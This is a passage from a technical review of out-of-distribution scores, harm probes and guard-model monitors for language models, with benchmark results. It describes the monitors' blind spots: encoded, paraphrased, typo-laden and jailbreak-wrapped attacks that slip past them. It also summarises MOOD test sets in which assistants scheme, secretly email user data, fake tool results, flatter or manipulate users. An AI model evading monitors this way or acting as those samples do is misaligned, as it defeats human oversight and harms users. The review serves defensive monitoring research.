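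Distance scores fail to detect unfamiliar inputs when the classifier has learned no features that distinguish them from its training data. Li and colleagues trained a network to recognise aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then tested whether Mahalanobis distance could identify pictures of dogs as unfamiliar. The AUROC was 0.537, barely above chance, because the network had not learned what separates cats from dogs.

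Even when the features contain the difference, they also contain many irrelevant directions. In four image models, Li and colleagues found the directions that best separated familiar images from a particular unfamiliar set. Computing the Mahalanobis distance with only those directions raised its AUROC by more than 10 points on average. But finding them required examples of the unfamiliar images, and the best directions for one unfamiliar set made the distance worse at detecting others.

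Classifier uncertainty can mislead too, because a classifier may be uncertain about a familiar input that is ambiguous. Li and colleagues used uncertainty to separate familiar photographs containing several objects from unfamiliar images, and the AUROC was only about 0.6. They also tested a language model trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another. When they set thresholds on the uncertainty scores to accept 95% of familiar sentence pairs, more than 92% of the pairs in each of two unfamiliar datasets also passed.

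Li and colleagues extend the argument to ensembles and Bayesian models. With enough training data, the plausible weight vectors converge, so their predictions agree even on unfamiliar inputs. In their experiment with a Bayesian classifier, detection got worse as the training set grew, but that experiment scored inputs by the confidence of the averaged output, not by variance. For the Bayesian linear probe in the previous section, more data of the same kind shrinks the variance of the score by about the same factor for every input, so the ranking of inputs by variance hardly changes. An operator could still use the ranking but would need to lower the threshold.

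Estimating density more accurately doesn't solve the problem either. Suppose familiar inputs follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and unfamiliar ones a normal distribution with mean 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. Under a perfect model of the familiar data, −2 and 2 are equally unusual, and the AUROC is about 0.86. A model centred far to the left fits the familiar data poorly, but it ranks inputs from lowest to highest value and reaches 0.92. The best OOD score depends on where the unfamiliar inputs lie, which can't be determined from the familiar data.

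Most of this evidence comes from image classifiers, and part of the argument is weaker for harm probes because they read the activations of a language model trained on a huge range of text. Those activations contain far more than the difference between harmful and harmless requests. But irrelevant directions are still a problem, which Li and colleagues found even in a large image model pretrained on internet-scale data. The best available detector did clearly worse there than a linear classifier trained on both in-distribution and OOD examples.

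### Predicting errors instead

A deployer could reply that the goal is to catch the probe's errors, not to detect unfamiliar inputs. If the probe is right about an Indonesian request, it doesn't matter that the training data was in English. By that standard, some of Li and colleagues' examples aren't failures. One of their unfamiliar sentence-pair datasets uses the same three labels as the training data, so the classifier may well have been right about many of the pairs that the uncertainty scores accepted.

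But if the goal is to predict errors, an OOD score should be compared with the probe's own confidence. In the toy example, one rule sets aside inputs with a probe score between 0.2 and 0.8, and another sets aside inputs far from both class means. Each is set to remove about 27% of familiar traffic. The table compares the rules on false alarms about the security students' questions and on missed attacks from a new group of harmful requests centred on (−2, 10).

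| Error | Caught by low confidence | Caught by distance |
|---|---|---|
| Students' harmless questions, flagged | 53% | about 25% |
| Harmful requests around (−2, 10), missed | 26% | 100% |

Distance does no better than random choice on the students' questions, and the same is true of confidence on the unfamiliar attacks. Either signal could look like the better predictor of errors, depending on which of these groups a test set contains.

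Image classifiers show a similar division. *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* (Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier, 2026) compared many scores by the area under risk-coverage curves. Scores based on the classifier's output probabilities best found errors on familiar images. Under larger shifts, scores based on the geometry of the features did better on convolutional networks, while other methods were more consistent on a vision transformer.

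That comparison can't show whether an OOD score predicts a harm probe's errors, though. Its unfamiliar images belonged to none of the classes the classifier was trained on, so every prediction about them was wrong, and detecting unfamiliar images was the same task as detecting errors. A harm probe can classify an unfamiliar request correctly, because the request is still either harmful or harmless.

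### A test of over 2,000 correctness probes

The broadest test with language models is ProbeDrift. Stacey, Orgad and colleagues (2026) used it to train and evaluate over 2,000 probes in *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness*. Those probes predict whether a language model's answer is correct, not whether an input is harmful. The language model therefore corresponds to the harm probe, and the correctness probe corresponds to the signal that should warn of the harm probe's errors.

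The tests used Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B on three datasets with short answers and three with long ones, including summaries of news articles. An automated scorer, AlignScore, rated each answer's factual consistency with a reference. Every probe had 1,800 training examples, which came from one of five sources:

1. the same dataset as the test questions
2. a range of other datasets, covering the same task and a different one
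3. one other dataset for the same task
4. several datasets for a different task
5. one dataset for a different task

SAPLMA is a small neural network that takes the language model's activations as input, and Uhead uses the model's attention patterns. SATMD trains a predictor on Mahalanobis distances and SATRMD trains one on relative Mahalanobis distances, so these two are the closest to the OOD scores described earlier. Sequence probability is the probability the language model assigned to its own answer, and it requires no training. The table gives the prediction-rejection ratio for Llama's short answers, averaged over three datasets. Its columns are in the same order as the list.

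| Method | Same dataset | Range of others | One, same task | Several, different task | One, different task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAPLMA, middle layer | 0.63 | 0.46 | 0.26 | 0.35 | 0.32 |
| SAPLMA, final layer | 0.54 | 0.26 | −0.12 | −0.14 | 0.18 |
| Uhead, two layers | 0.63 | 0.15 | 0.15 | −0.27 | −0.36 |
| SATMD | 0.30 | 0.35 | −0.15 | 0.21 | 0.15 |
| SATRMD | 0.47 | 0.17 | −0.11 | 0.21 | 0.13 |
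| Sequence probability | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.57 |

SATMD scored 0.30 on familiar data and usually less under shift, where its scores ranged from −0.15 to 0.35. The exception, 0.35, came from training on a range of other datasets, and a designer relying on that test alone would have badly overestimated the method. With Gemma, SATMD scored 0.41 on familiar data and between −0.06 and 0.27 elsewhere. Uhead and the middle-layer SAPLMA both scored 0.63 on familiar data but diverged to −0.36 and 0.32 in the last column.

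Sequence probability beat every probe in the table under every shift. Its score stayed at 0.57 because the test questions never changed and it has no training data, so the result doesn't show that the method works on unfamiliar questions. On long answers it was useless, with ratios of −0.01 for Llama and −0.10 for Gemma. The probes also did poorly on these. The middle-layer SAPLMA scored 0.32 when trained on the same dataset and 0.12 or less otherwise.

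Part of that collapse depends on how the researchers defined a correct answer. When a language model judged correctness in both training and evaluation, the middle-layer probe's performance dropped less on long answers. The five settings also differ in more than their distance from the test data, because, as Stacey and colleagues acknowledge, a new task usually means a different subject, answer length and difficulty.

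Stacey and colleagues projected the activations onto two directions chosen to predict correctness on the training data, to explain the failures. With familiar data, right and wrong answers formed partly separate groups. The groups overlapped more when the training data came from other datasets, and they largely merged when it came from a different task. Yet linear probes trained and tested on each dataset separately still did well. The activations therefore still contained information about correctness, but the relation between activations and correctness had changed, which is concept shift at the level of activations.

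Stacey and colleagues then used Mahalanobis distance to choose how much to rely on each of two signals, rather than to predict errors directly. Their method, Hybrid Back-Off, uses the middle-layer SAPLMA probe for familiar inputs and shifts towards sequence probability as the distance grows. On Llama's short answers, its ratio was 0.66 on familiar data, 0.61 after training on a range of other datasets, and 0.57 in the other three settings. It kept the probe's advantage on familiar questions and lost little elsewhere.

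The distance was useful there because the operator had a better signal to switch to. On long answers, where sequence probability carries no information, Hybrid Back-Off scored only 0.20 for Llama and 0.03 for Gemma on familiar data, while the probe alone scored 0.32 on both models. The method also ranks each input against the whole test set, so a live system would need a different way to put the two signals on the same scale.

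### What carries over to harm probes

ProbeDrift's numbers for correctness probably don't transfer to harm probes, because correctness and harm are different properties. The mechanism is more likely to transfer, since harm probes read the same kind of activations and also fail on new data that still contains the information they need. If the relation between activations and labels changes, a rule learned on old data for turning distance into a chance of error, such as SATMD, can fail too. Raw distance without a trained predictor could do better or worse, but ProbeDrift did not test it.

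A harm probe has no direct equivalent of sequence probability, because it produces a score rather than an answer to which the language model has already assigned a probability. The closest substitute is a second judgement of the same request by a guard model or the language model itself. Hybrid Back-Off suggests testing that substitute on unfamiliar inputs before relying on it for such inputs.

Stacey and colleagues' design advice also needs checking. They found that middle layers were more robust than the final one, and averaging over the answer's tokens was more robust than reading the last token. *The Geometry of Harmfulness in LLMs through Subconcept Probing* gives some support for the finding about layers. On Llama-3.1-8B, its harm probes detected HarmBench prompts well at intermediate layers and missed more at the first and last ones, although this test used only 100 harmful prompts.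 But *Latent Undertow* (David, Fomin and LeVi, 2026), which studies malicious prompts, reports that late layers of the same model are competitive under distribution shift. Averaging can also dilute a short attack in a long prompt.

### Errors on requests that look familiar

In Schwarz's matched pairs, the probes blocked most of the harmless requests. An OOD score fitted to both classes could easily treat these requests as familiar, so the familiar-but-wrong category could be large. However, Schwarz's main experiments don't include such a score.

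When Schwarz chose a new threshold using some of the pairs and tested it on others, 23 to 33% of decisions were still wrong, depending on the language model. Classifiers that only counted words or short character sequences did worse, with AUROCs of 0.535 and 0.567 on the main pairs, so the activations contained information beyond vocabulary.

Better training data and a different fitting method helped much more. Schwarz collected 4,082 reference requests in 43 categories and fitted linear scores that accounted for the activations' covariance, much as the Mahalanobis distance does. One score had an AUROC of 0.945 to 0.974 on the main pairs across three language models, without training on any pairs. With thresholds taken from the reference data, two such scores caught 87 to 97% of the harmful requests in the main set and blocked 13 to 26% of the harmless ones. On three other sets of pairs,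 they blocked at most 14% of the harmless requests but caught 56 to 91% of the harmful ones. Many of the original errors were therefore avoidable, though the comparison doesn't separate the effect of the new data from that of the new method.

Other errors are unavoidable for any method that uses only activations. Schwarz points out that the correct label can depend on a person's intent and authorisation as well as on the text. If an authorised incident responder and a criminal send the same request in the same context, the activations will be identical. So will the probe's score, the distance to training examples and the disagreement among probes, so none of them can be used to detect that the probe is wrong about one of the two requests.

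### Shifts that spoil the threshold or the ranking

A distribution shift can make a probe's threshold unsuitable, worsen its ranking of inputs, or both. Luo, Deng and colleagues (2026) measured the two effects separately in *Measuring the Wrong Thing*. Their classifier, which closely resembles a harm probe, inserts a short learned marker into the prompt and scores harmful intent from the language model's attention to that marker. They trained it on 2,000 prompts from BeaverTails, a collection of safe and harmful prompts.

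The table gives AUROC and F1, which combines precision and recall into a score from 0 to 1. WildJailbreak is a separate collection of harmful and benign prompts, including jailbreaks. The last column shows F1 after the researchers moved the threshold using labelled examples from the new data.

| Test data | AUROC | F1, original threshold | F1, new threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar prompts | 0.985 | 0.925 | 0.937 |
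| English round-trip translation | 0.987 | 0.950 | 0.950 |
| Paraphrases | 0.858 | 0.734 | 0.769 |
| WildJailbreak | 0.850 | 0.559 | 0.664 |
| Chinese translation | 0.802 | 0.731 | 0.719 |
| French translation | 0.778 | 0.688 | 0.749 |

Luo and colleagues conclude that thresholds fail before rankings do. The clearest support comes from WildJailbreak, where F1 fell by 0.37 and AUROC fell by 0.14. Much of that difference came from a change in the share of harmful prompts. After the researchers reweighted both datasets to make the classes equally common, the original threshold came within 0.006 of the best possible F1. On the Chinese prompts, the two measures fell by similar amounts and a new threshold didn't help.

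A threshold based on a false-positive rate was also fragile. Luo and colleagues set one using familiar benign prompts, and its recall on WildJailbreak was 3%, compared with 25% for an ideal threshold. A change in the highest-scoring benign prompts alone can cause this kind of failure. False-positive rates can also drift after a model update, which a later section covers.

When Luo and colleagues encoded both harmful and benign prompts in base64 or one of two simple letter-substitution codes, AUROC fell to between 0.50 and 0.52, so the ranking was close to chance. When they encoded only the harmful prompts, AUROC was between 0.85 and 0.89, but these higher figures came from recognising the encoding. On that same task, a measure of how evenly the prompts used different characters scored at least 0.997 without using a language model.

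The same mistake could make an OOD score look much better than it is. If every attack in a test is encoded and every benign prompt is ordinary text, a score that detects only encoding will seem to predict the probe's missed attacks almost perfectly. On real traffic, that score would also flag a programmer's harmless base64 string. A fair test needs both harmful and harmless examples in each unfamiliar format.

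An OOD score also doesn't show which remedy a shift needs. Paraphrased and encoded prompts both differ from the training data, but a new threshold slightly improves decisions about paraphrased prompts and can't help with encoded ones. Translating prompts out of English and back didn't measurably worsen the probe's performance. An operator needs labelled examples from the shifted traffic to tell these cases apart.

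Luo and colleagues also found that attacks the classifier misses can be more dangerous than those it catches. They added jailbreak wrappers to 100 harmful requests, and Llama produced harmful answers to 27 of them. The classifier tended to give these successful attacks lower scores than the failed ones, with an AUROC of 0.220 for predicting success. At a false-positive rate of about 6%, it blocked 42.5% of the failed attacks but only 14.8% of the successful ones. If an OOD score found only the missed attacks that the language model would have refused anyway, it would lower the measured error rate without preventing much harm. The result is based on 27 successes and automated judges, but the researchers saw similar patterns with other internal signals and several attack methods.

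### Typos that move the activation

Some inputs that look unusual in activation space are ordinary to a human reader. David and colleagues studied typing errors with a linear harm probe that reads the last token of the user's message at the final layer of Llama-3.1-8B. Its data consisted of 168,440 examples from 29 public datasets.

A typo's effect can be measured as the angle between a token's activations before and after the change. Across three language models, this angle averaged 43 to 56 degrees at the typo itself and fell below 15% of its original size about ten tokens later. A typo near the end of a message can still affect the token the probe reads. Changing "France" to "Crance" in a question about the country's capital rotated that token's activation by 44 degrees, more than the average of 34.6 degrees between two unrelated prompts.

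The researchers then added an average of 3.3 such edits to each message, including typos near the end and changes to punctuation and capitalization. Recall at a 1% false-positive rate fell from 97.4% to 85.4%, while AUROC fell only from 0.998 to 0.993. The edits rarely changed the meaning. A language model judge found that the models had understood the intent the same way in 94.6% of prompt pairs, in a sample that also included much heavier corruption.

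An OOD score computed from the same activation might well rise on these messages, though David and colleagues did not measure one. Even if it did, most of its warnings would be about messages the probe classified correctly, because the probe still caught 85.4% of the malicious messages. The warnings would also be frequent, since earlier research that David and colleagues cite found typos or grammatical errors in over 40% of real user inputs.

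Making the probe less sensitive to typos worked better than flagging them would. Training on messages with random typing errors raised recall on the edited messages to 93.8%. Another approach was to add a fixed suffix of about 30 tokens after the user's message, retrain the probe to read the end of the suffix, and remove the suffix before the language model replied. This gave a recall of 99.3% on clean messages and 98.7% on edited ones. Probes that read the whole message lost at most 0.5 points to these edits, but one that averaged over all tokens lost 16.8 points when every second word contained a typo.

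These results support Li and colleagues' broader argument that it is often better to build a classifier that handles mild shifts correctly than to detect them. The two aims can conflict. When they trained an image classifier to be uncertain about a collection of unfamiliar images, detection improved on most of their benchmarks, but accuracy on altered versions of familiar images fell by more than 10%.

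### The missing experiment

No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have tested whether an OOD score is higher on the inputs a harm probe gets wrong, although an appendix could contain a result that this review missed. Existing studies of harm probes instead report accuracy, AUROC or recall on shifted data. Other researchers have added OOD scores to guard models and measured the gain in recall, as the next section describes, but this tests the combined detector, not whether the OOD score predicts the original classifier's errors.

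To test whether an OOD score predicts a harm probe's errors, a researcher could run the probe at a fixed threshold on several kinds of shifted data, each with harmful and harmless examples, and record every error. They would then compute the prediction-rejection ratio for the OOD score and for the probe's own confidence, and check whether combining the two did better than confidence alone. They would need to compute the ratio within each dataset as well as across all of them, because a score that was merely higher on harder datasets could do well overall without separating right decisions from wrong ones within any dataset. Even a good result on ordinary traffic might not hold for people trying to evade the monitor, since they can search for inputs that keep both the probe's score and the OOD score low.

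The main practical difficulty is finding enough missed attacks. If one request in 1,000 is harmful and the probe catches 90% of them, collecting 100 missed attacks from live traffic would require correctly labelling about a million requests. Curated test sets avoid this labelling, but the result then depends on which unfamiliar inputs the researcher included.

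## Testing OOD scores on failures absent from training

MOOD (Misalignment Out Of Distribution), a benchmark released in May 2026, comes closest to the missing experiment, though its classifiers are guard models rather than probes. The benchmark measures whether a monitor catches more unforeseen failures when it flags unusual conversations as well as harmful-looking ones.

### A restricted training set

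Commercial guard models have trained on so much safety data that researchers can rarely be sure a given failure is new to them. The MOOD researchers therefore trained their own guard models on a restricted set of safe and unsafe conversations. They then assembled seven test sets of failures that the training set lacks:

- **Jailbreaks:** the user disguises a harmful request, for example with a letter-substitution code, and the assistant complies.
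- **Missing tools:** the assistant misuses a software tool or invents its results. In one case a playlist tool returns an error and the assistant announces that the playlist is ready.
- **Hidden tool calls:** the assistant checks whether 17 is prime, as asked, but also emails the user's data to someone without mentioning it.
- **Insecure code:** the assistant writes code with a security hole.
- **Scheming:** the assistant's visible reasoning plans to harm the user and conceal the plan.
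- **Extreme sycophancy:** the assistant flatters the user to an absurd degree.
- **Controlling:** the assistant subtly pushes the user towards self-damaging choices.

Jailbreaks are the closest to what a harm probe is meant to detect. In most of the other sets, the failure is in the assistant's reply, and the user may have asked for nothing harmful. Each set was also constructed around one defining property, so its conversations are probably more clear-cut than failures in live traffic.

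To check for leakage, the researchers gave a language model judge a description of each defining property and had it search samples of the data for matches. The judge found the property in 92.8 to 100% of the test conversations. In the guard models' training data, it found matches in 0.3 to 2.9% of conversations for six of the sets and 7.8% for controlling. The researchers attributed most of these matches to judge errors. The guard models do best on controlling, which is also the least novel set if some of the matches are real. Training and test conversations overlapped heavily in length and reading level, so a detector couldn't succeed just by measuring length.

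Each monitor's threshold is set to flag 1% of safe conversations that resemble the training data. This does not limit the monitor's false alarm rate on unfamiliar safe conversations.

### Perplexity as an OOD score

One of the two main OOD scores in MOOD is the Mahalanobis distance, computed from the guard model's final-layer activations on safe training conversations. The other is perplexity, which measures how badly a language model predicts a text. For a text of T tokens,

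perplexity = exp(−(1/T) × sum of log(probability of each token given the ones before it))

The researchers fine-tuned a language model to predict both the user's and the assistant's messages in the safe training conversations, so text unlike those conversations should have a higher perplexity. The perplexity formula divides by T, the number of tokens, because each extra token lowers the probability of the whole text, which would otherwise make any long conversation look unusual. If the model gives every token a probability of 0.5, the perplexity is 2.

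Perplexity responds to some kinds of shift much more than others. *Types of Out-of-Distribution Texts and How to Detect Them* (2021) compared it with a classifier's confidence. With short film reviews as the familiar data, perplexity detected reviews of businesses with an AUROC of 0.987, compared with 0.575 for confidence. Confidence did better on news stories from unseen categories, with 0.789 compared with 0.602 for perplexity. The film-review classifier was right about 94.4% of the business reviews, slightly more than on familiar ones, so it would have correctly classified nearly all the business reviews that perplexity flagged. Repetition lowers perplexity because repeated text is easy to predict, and an attacker could presumably exploit that.

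Perplexity can become less informative about output quality when inputs differ from the training data. *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Selective Generation for Conditional Language Models* (2022) reports that the rank correlation between perplexity and human ratings of summaries was 0.256 on familiar articles and 0.068 on an unfamiliar dataset.

### Adding the two scores

The MOOD researchers combined the guard model's score with an OOD score by a weighted sum:

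S = S_guard + λ × S_OOD

The weight λ is needed because the two scores have different scales. Mahalanobis distances in MOOD are typically between 50 and 100, while the guard model's raw scores are far smaller. Suppose λ is 0.1 and the threshold for S is 6.

| Conversation | Guard score | Distance | Combined score | Flagged? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar and safe | −4 | 60 | 2 | No |
| Familiar attack | 3 | 60 | 9 | Yes |
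| New kind of jailbreak | −1 | 90 | 8 | Yes |
| Harmless, in a new language | −5 | 120 | 7 | Yes |

A larger λ catches more unusual conversations. It also gives ordinary variation in distance more weight, which raises the threshold and eventually lets familiar attacks through. The researchers chose the largest λ that didn't reduce recall on familiar unsafe conversations at the 1% false-positive rate. This rule uses no OOD data, so the seven test sets stay unseen. But it does use the familiar unsafe test conversations, so the combined monitor's recall on them can't fall below the guard model's.

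There is some theory behind a weighted sum. Franc, Paplham and Prusa (2024), in *SCOD*, studied a classifier that should decline to decide about unfamiliar inputs and about familiar ones it would probably get wrong. They proved that the best score for declining is

expected error + weight × (density of unfamiliar inputs / density of familiar inputs)

where the weight rises with the cost of accepting an unfamiliar input. MOOD's sum has this shape but different ingredients. The guard score estimates harm, whereas the theory calls for the chance that the classifier is wrong, and the OOD scores use only the familiar data. Higher recall in MOOD therefore shows that the combined monitor catches more harm, not that the OOD score predicts the guard model's errors.

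Franc and colleagues also proved that no method can reliably learn the best rule from familiar data alone without assumptions about the distributions. So a λ that doesn't worsen results on familiar attacks could be far too large or too small for the next unfamiliar kind. Their method estimates the density ratio from an unlabelled mixture of familiar and unfamiliar inputs, which an operator could record from live traffic.

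### Recall by type of failure

The table gives recall in percent for monitors built on Gemma 2 9B, a 9-billion-parameter language model. The ensemble consists of five guard models.

| Test set | Guard model | Ensemble | Guard + perplexity | Guard + Mahalanobis | Guard + both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar unsafe | 90.8 | 90.3 | 91.1 | 91.3 | 91.1 |
| Jailbreaks | 46.3 | 48.4 | 61.1 | 64.7 | 70.0 |
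| Missing tools | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 2.7 | 0.7 |
| Hidden tool calls | 2.8 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 8.5 | 2.2 |
| Insecure code | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.1 | 1.8 | 0.6 |
| Scheming | 37.1 | 28.8 | 45.7 | 47.7 | 51.4 |
| Sycophancy | 49.9 | 48.2 | 58.6 | 53.8 | 59.9 |
| Controlling | 82.7 | 80.4 | 88.1 | 87.8 | 89.7 |
| Published average | 38.8 | 37.1 | 43.1 | 44.8 | 45.7 |
| Average of the seven unseen sets | 31.3 | 29.5 | 36.3 | 38.1 | 39.2 |

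Including the familiar unsafe conversations inflates the published averages by about seven points. Without those conversations, the comparison hardly changes, and the gain from both detectors rises slightly, from 6.9 to 7.9 points.

That gain comes almost entirely from four of the sets. Detection of jailbreaks improved most, by nearly 24 points. Every monitor caught less than 2% of the insecure code set. A monitor that flagged conversations at random would catch 1% at this threshold, so several of the figures for tools and code are worse than chance. On the three tool and code sets, the Mahalanobis distance also did better alone than with perplexity, apparently because perplexity's weak signal there weakened the combined score.

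The benefit depends on the threshold. At a false-positive rate of 0.5%, adding both detectors raised the published average only from 33.7% to 35.5%. At 2%, adding Mahalanobis distance alone raised it from 44.1% to 56.3%. At 1%, the same comparison gives 43.1% and 44.8% for the two Mahalanobis combinations, slightly below the main results, so a difference of a point or two between detectors means little.

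The researchers also asked instruction-tuned models to rate how well a conversation complied with a written policy and how certain they were. The compliance rating alone averaged only 18.2%. Familiar safe conversations occasionally got very bad ratings, so keeping false alarms to 1% required an extreme threshold that most failures didn't reach. Adding the certainty rating to the guard model raised its average slightly, to 41.2%.

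### Why the detectors missed so much

The five guard models in the ensemble gave highly correlated scores, so together they behaved much like one model, as classifiers that share a shortcut would. The ensemble was sometimes worse than a single guard model, but with Qwen2.5 7B it averaged 33.5%, compared with 32.0% for one model.

MOOD's ensemble score is the highest of the five outputs, so it measures disagreement only indirectly. If four models return 0.1 and the fifth returns 0.6, they disagree, but the conversation still passes if the threshold is 0.9. A score based on the outputs' variance might have performed differently, although highly correlated outputs would limit it too.

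Perplexity failed on tool deception because it averages over all tokens, and only a few were surprising. In one test conversation, a user asks for a pizza and the assistant calls a mortgage calculator, but the loan figures look sensible and hardly any token is unexpected. Suppose a 100-token text has a perplexity of 2. If one token's probability drops from 0.5 to 0.001, the perplexity rises only to 2.13. If instead 30 tokens drop to 0.05, as they might in gushing flattery, it doubles to about 4.

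The researchers plotted the Qwen2.5 32B guard model's activations along their main directions of variation. Familiar conversations lay mostly along a single line from safe to unsafe. Sycophantic and controlling conversations fell along the same line, so their activations looked familiar. Tool deception and insecure code lay further from that line, and the researchers report that recall on those sets rose most when they added the Mahalanobis distance.

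That last claim holds only for relative increases. Recall rose from 0.0% to 3.2% on insecure code and from 0.6% to 3.6% on missing tools. In absolute terms, sycophancy and controlling gained more, at over six percentage points each. Being off the line evidently made the insecure code and missing tools conversations somewhat unusual, but rarely unusual enough to cross the threshold.

The researchers suspect that training a guard model makes it lose distinctions that the training labels don't require. Li and colleagues saw the same problem in their image classifier, which couldn't recognise dogs as unfamiliar.

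### Larger models and more varied data

All the main monitors improved with size in the Qwen2.5 family. The guard model's average recall was 29.3% with 1.5 billion parameters, 32.0% with 7 billion and 36.0% with 32 billion. Adding both OOD scores to the smallest guard model raised its average recall to 36.7%, a slightly larger gain than making the model about 20 times larger.

The Gemma results are less favourable. The smallest Gemma monitor, with 2 billion parameters, reached 34.8% with both detectors, below the 40.4% for the 27-billion-parameter guard model alone. The largest monitor reached 40.8% with both detectors, compared with 45.7% for the 9-billion-parameter version. The researchers used the same training settings for every size and suggest that the largest model needed different ones.

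A guard model trained on enough kinds of failure might not need an OOD score. To test this, the researchers held out each test set in turn and trained one guard model on the original data plus the other six sets. They compared its detections on the held-out set with the combined detections of six guard models, each trained on the original data plus one of the other sets. Similarity between sets could help both the single model and the group of six, so any advantage for the single model should come from learning varied failures together.

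With Gemma 2 9B, the single model caught 81.6% of scheming, compared with 58.4% for the six together, and 40.7% of hidden tool calls, compared with 23.5%. It did worse on jailbreaks, with 61.2% compared with 68.6%, and results on the remaining sets differed by less than three points. The researchers conclude that varied data helps with some failures but isn't a dependable solution.

The comparison probably understates the value of varied data, though. Each of the six models has its own 1% false-positive rate, so flagging whatever any of them flags could produce false alarms on up to 6% of familiar safe conversations, while the single model is held to 1%. The single model's recall also averages 51.8% over the seven sets, compared with 39.2% for the original guard model with both OOD scores. Much of that lead comes from the two tool-deception sets, which resemble each other, and from scheming,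 while the OOD scores did better on jailbreaks. An operator who can collect examples of a new failure should therefore train on them, and OOD scores are more useful for failures that nobody has collected yet.

### False alarms in an unfamiliar language

The MOOD paper measures false alarms on safe conversations in Swahili, a language almost absent from the training data. All the monitors in the table use Gemma 2 9B and a threshold that flags 1% of familiar safe conversations.

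| Monitor | Average recall, % | Safe Swahili conversations flagged, % |
|---|---|---|
| Guard model | 38.8 | 0.0 |
| Guard + certainty rating | 41.2 | 1.1 |
| Guard + perplexity | 43.1 | 10.9 |
| Guard + Mahalanobis | 44.8 | 98.4 |
| Guard + both | 45.7 | 97.8 |
| Guard + Mahalanobis, fitted with 20 Swahili examples | 44.8 | 7.6 |

Mahalanobis distance made the monitor unusable in Swahili. Perplexity provided most of the gain in recall while adding about a ninth as many false alarms. When the researchers added 20 safe Swahili conversations to the data used to fit the Mahalanobis distance, false alarms fell from 98.4% to 7.6% and average recall didn't change. They take this as support for their claim that developers can very easily remove such false alarms after verifying that the conversations are benign.

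The mechanism is plausible for a group as uniform as one language. Suppose a detector was fitted to n conversations and the designer adds m more that all deviate from the mean in the same direction. The extra variance in that direction shrinks a distance D along it to about

D / √(1 + (m/n) × D²)

With n = 10,000 and m = 20, a distance of 100 falls to about 22. Benign conversations that are each unusual in their own way don't share a direction, so 20 examples would barely reduce the distance of the next one.

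One language that the researchers chose in advance is weak evidence for a general claim. Even after the fix, the false-alarm rate in Swahili was nearly eight times the target. On live traffic, an operator would first have to notice each unfamiliar group and review its flagged inputs. *Rethinking Jailbreak Detection of Large Vision Language Models with Representational Contrastive Scoring* found a similar surge of false alarms on unfamiliar benign prompts and suggests a more flexible fit. Its Mahalanobis version fits a separate Gaussian to each dataset, so an operator could add a new language as its own cluster without loosening the fit for everything else.

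The fix could also hide attacks. A harmful request in Swahili deviates from the training data in much the same direction as a harmless one, so the 20 examples would make both score as closer to that data. MOOD contains no unsafe Swahili conversations, so the unchanged recall doesn't measure whether the fix hides them. The guard model made no errors on safe Swahili, which could be because it handles the language well or because it labels everything in Swahili safe.

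Unfamiliar groups in live traffic aren't always benign either. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (2026) describes a guardrail that Sangfor runs in production. The system keeps conversations that are further from the training data than 99% of training examples are from one another, groups similar ones, and sends each group of at least 30 for review. Sangfor found requests in its traffic for help with gambling operations that the guardrail had been letting through. Such requests use ordinary wording, but their topic was missing from training. Adding a group like that to the benign data without review would have made the gap permanent.

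### Probes on a frozen model

MOOD also computed the Mahalanobis distance using the original pretrained Gemma 2 9B, which is closer to what a harm probe reads. When this distance was combined with the same guard model, most of the benefit disappeared.

| Activations used for the distance | Average over tokens | Maximum over tokens | Last token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained model | 39.3% | 40.0% | 39.4% |
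| Guard model | 39.3% | 40.6% | 44.8% |

The guard model alone averaged 38.8%, so a distance computed from the frozen model added at most 1.2 points. On jailbreaks, this distance raised recall from 46.3% to between 50.0% and 53.0%, compared with 64.7% for the best version. The researchers' explanation is that guard training concentrates safety-related information in the last token by attaching the classifier there. The last token is also the only one whose activation can draw on the whole conversation.

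For a harm probe, the frozen-model figures are more relevant, and they suggest that the large gain on jailbreaks would be hard to reproduce. They aren't decisive, because all these distances come from the final layer, while Bai and colleagues got their best results from middle layers, which MOOD doesn't test. Perplexity is easier to carry over to a probe because it doesn't depend on the classifier's activations, but it requires running a second, fine-tuned language model on every conversation, which uses up much of the compute a probe saves.

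The base classifier would also differ. *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Model's Own Behaviour* (2026) tested 38 activation-based harm detectors across 15 language models, using harmful and benign requests rewritten with new wording, persuasive framing or jailbreak-style wrappers. Linear probes and small neural networks did about as well as classifiers trained on sentence embeddings of the same examples. In every model, Latent Guard, a published activation monitor, ranked harm less accurately than a classifier based on weighted word counts. A monitor that weak leaves more attacks for an OOD score to catch, but if the rewritten attacks produce activations similar to those in the training data, the OOD score will also miss them.

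## Detecting shift across a stream of traffic

The OOD scores described so far compare one input at a time with the training data, so they can't detect a change made up entirely of familiar-looking inputs. The security students' questions in the toy example are such inputs. If students suddenly send 20% of a service's requests, the share of traffic that the probe flags rises from 1% to about 16%. An operator who compares this week's scores with last week's would see the change at once, but wouldn't know whether the extra flags were attacks or harmless questions.

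Averaging scores over a window of inputs also makes small changes visible. Suppose benign scores have a standard deviation of 1 before the sigmoid, and something raises all of them by 0.3. No single score looks unusual, but the average of 100 scores rises by three times its standard error.

### Comparing two samples

A two-sample test takes a reference sample and a window of recent traffic, and measures whether they differ more than two samples from the same population usually would. The Kolmogorov-Smirnov (KS) test does this for single numbers, such as probe scores. For every value x, it computes the share of each sample at or below x, and its statistic is the largest gap between the two shares:

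D = maximum over x of |share of window ≤ x − share of reference ≤ x|

Suppose the reference scores are 0.05, 0.10, 0.15, 0.20 and 0.60, and the window's scores are 0.12, 0.30, 0.40, 0.70 and 0.80. The table gives the gap at several values of x.

| x | Reference at or below x | Window at or below x | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.4 | 0.0 | 0.4 |
| 0.15 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| 0.20 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
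| 0.40 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| 0.60 | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.4 |

The largest gap is 0.6, at x = 0.20. With only five scores in each sample, chance alone produces a gap at least this large about 36% of the time. With 50 scores in each, chance would produce one about one time in 100 million.

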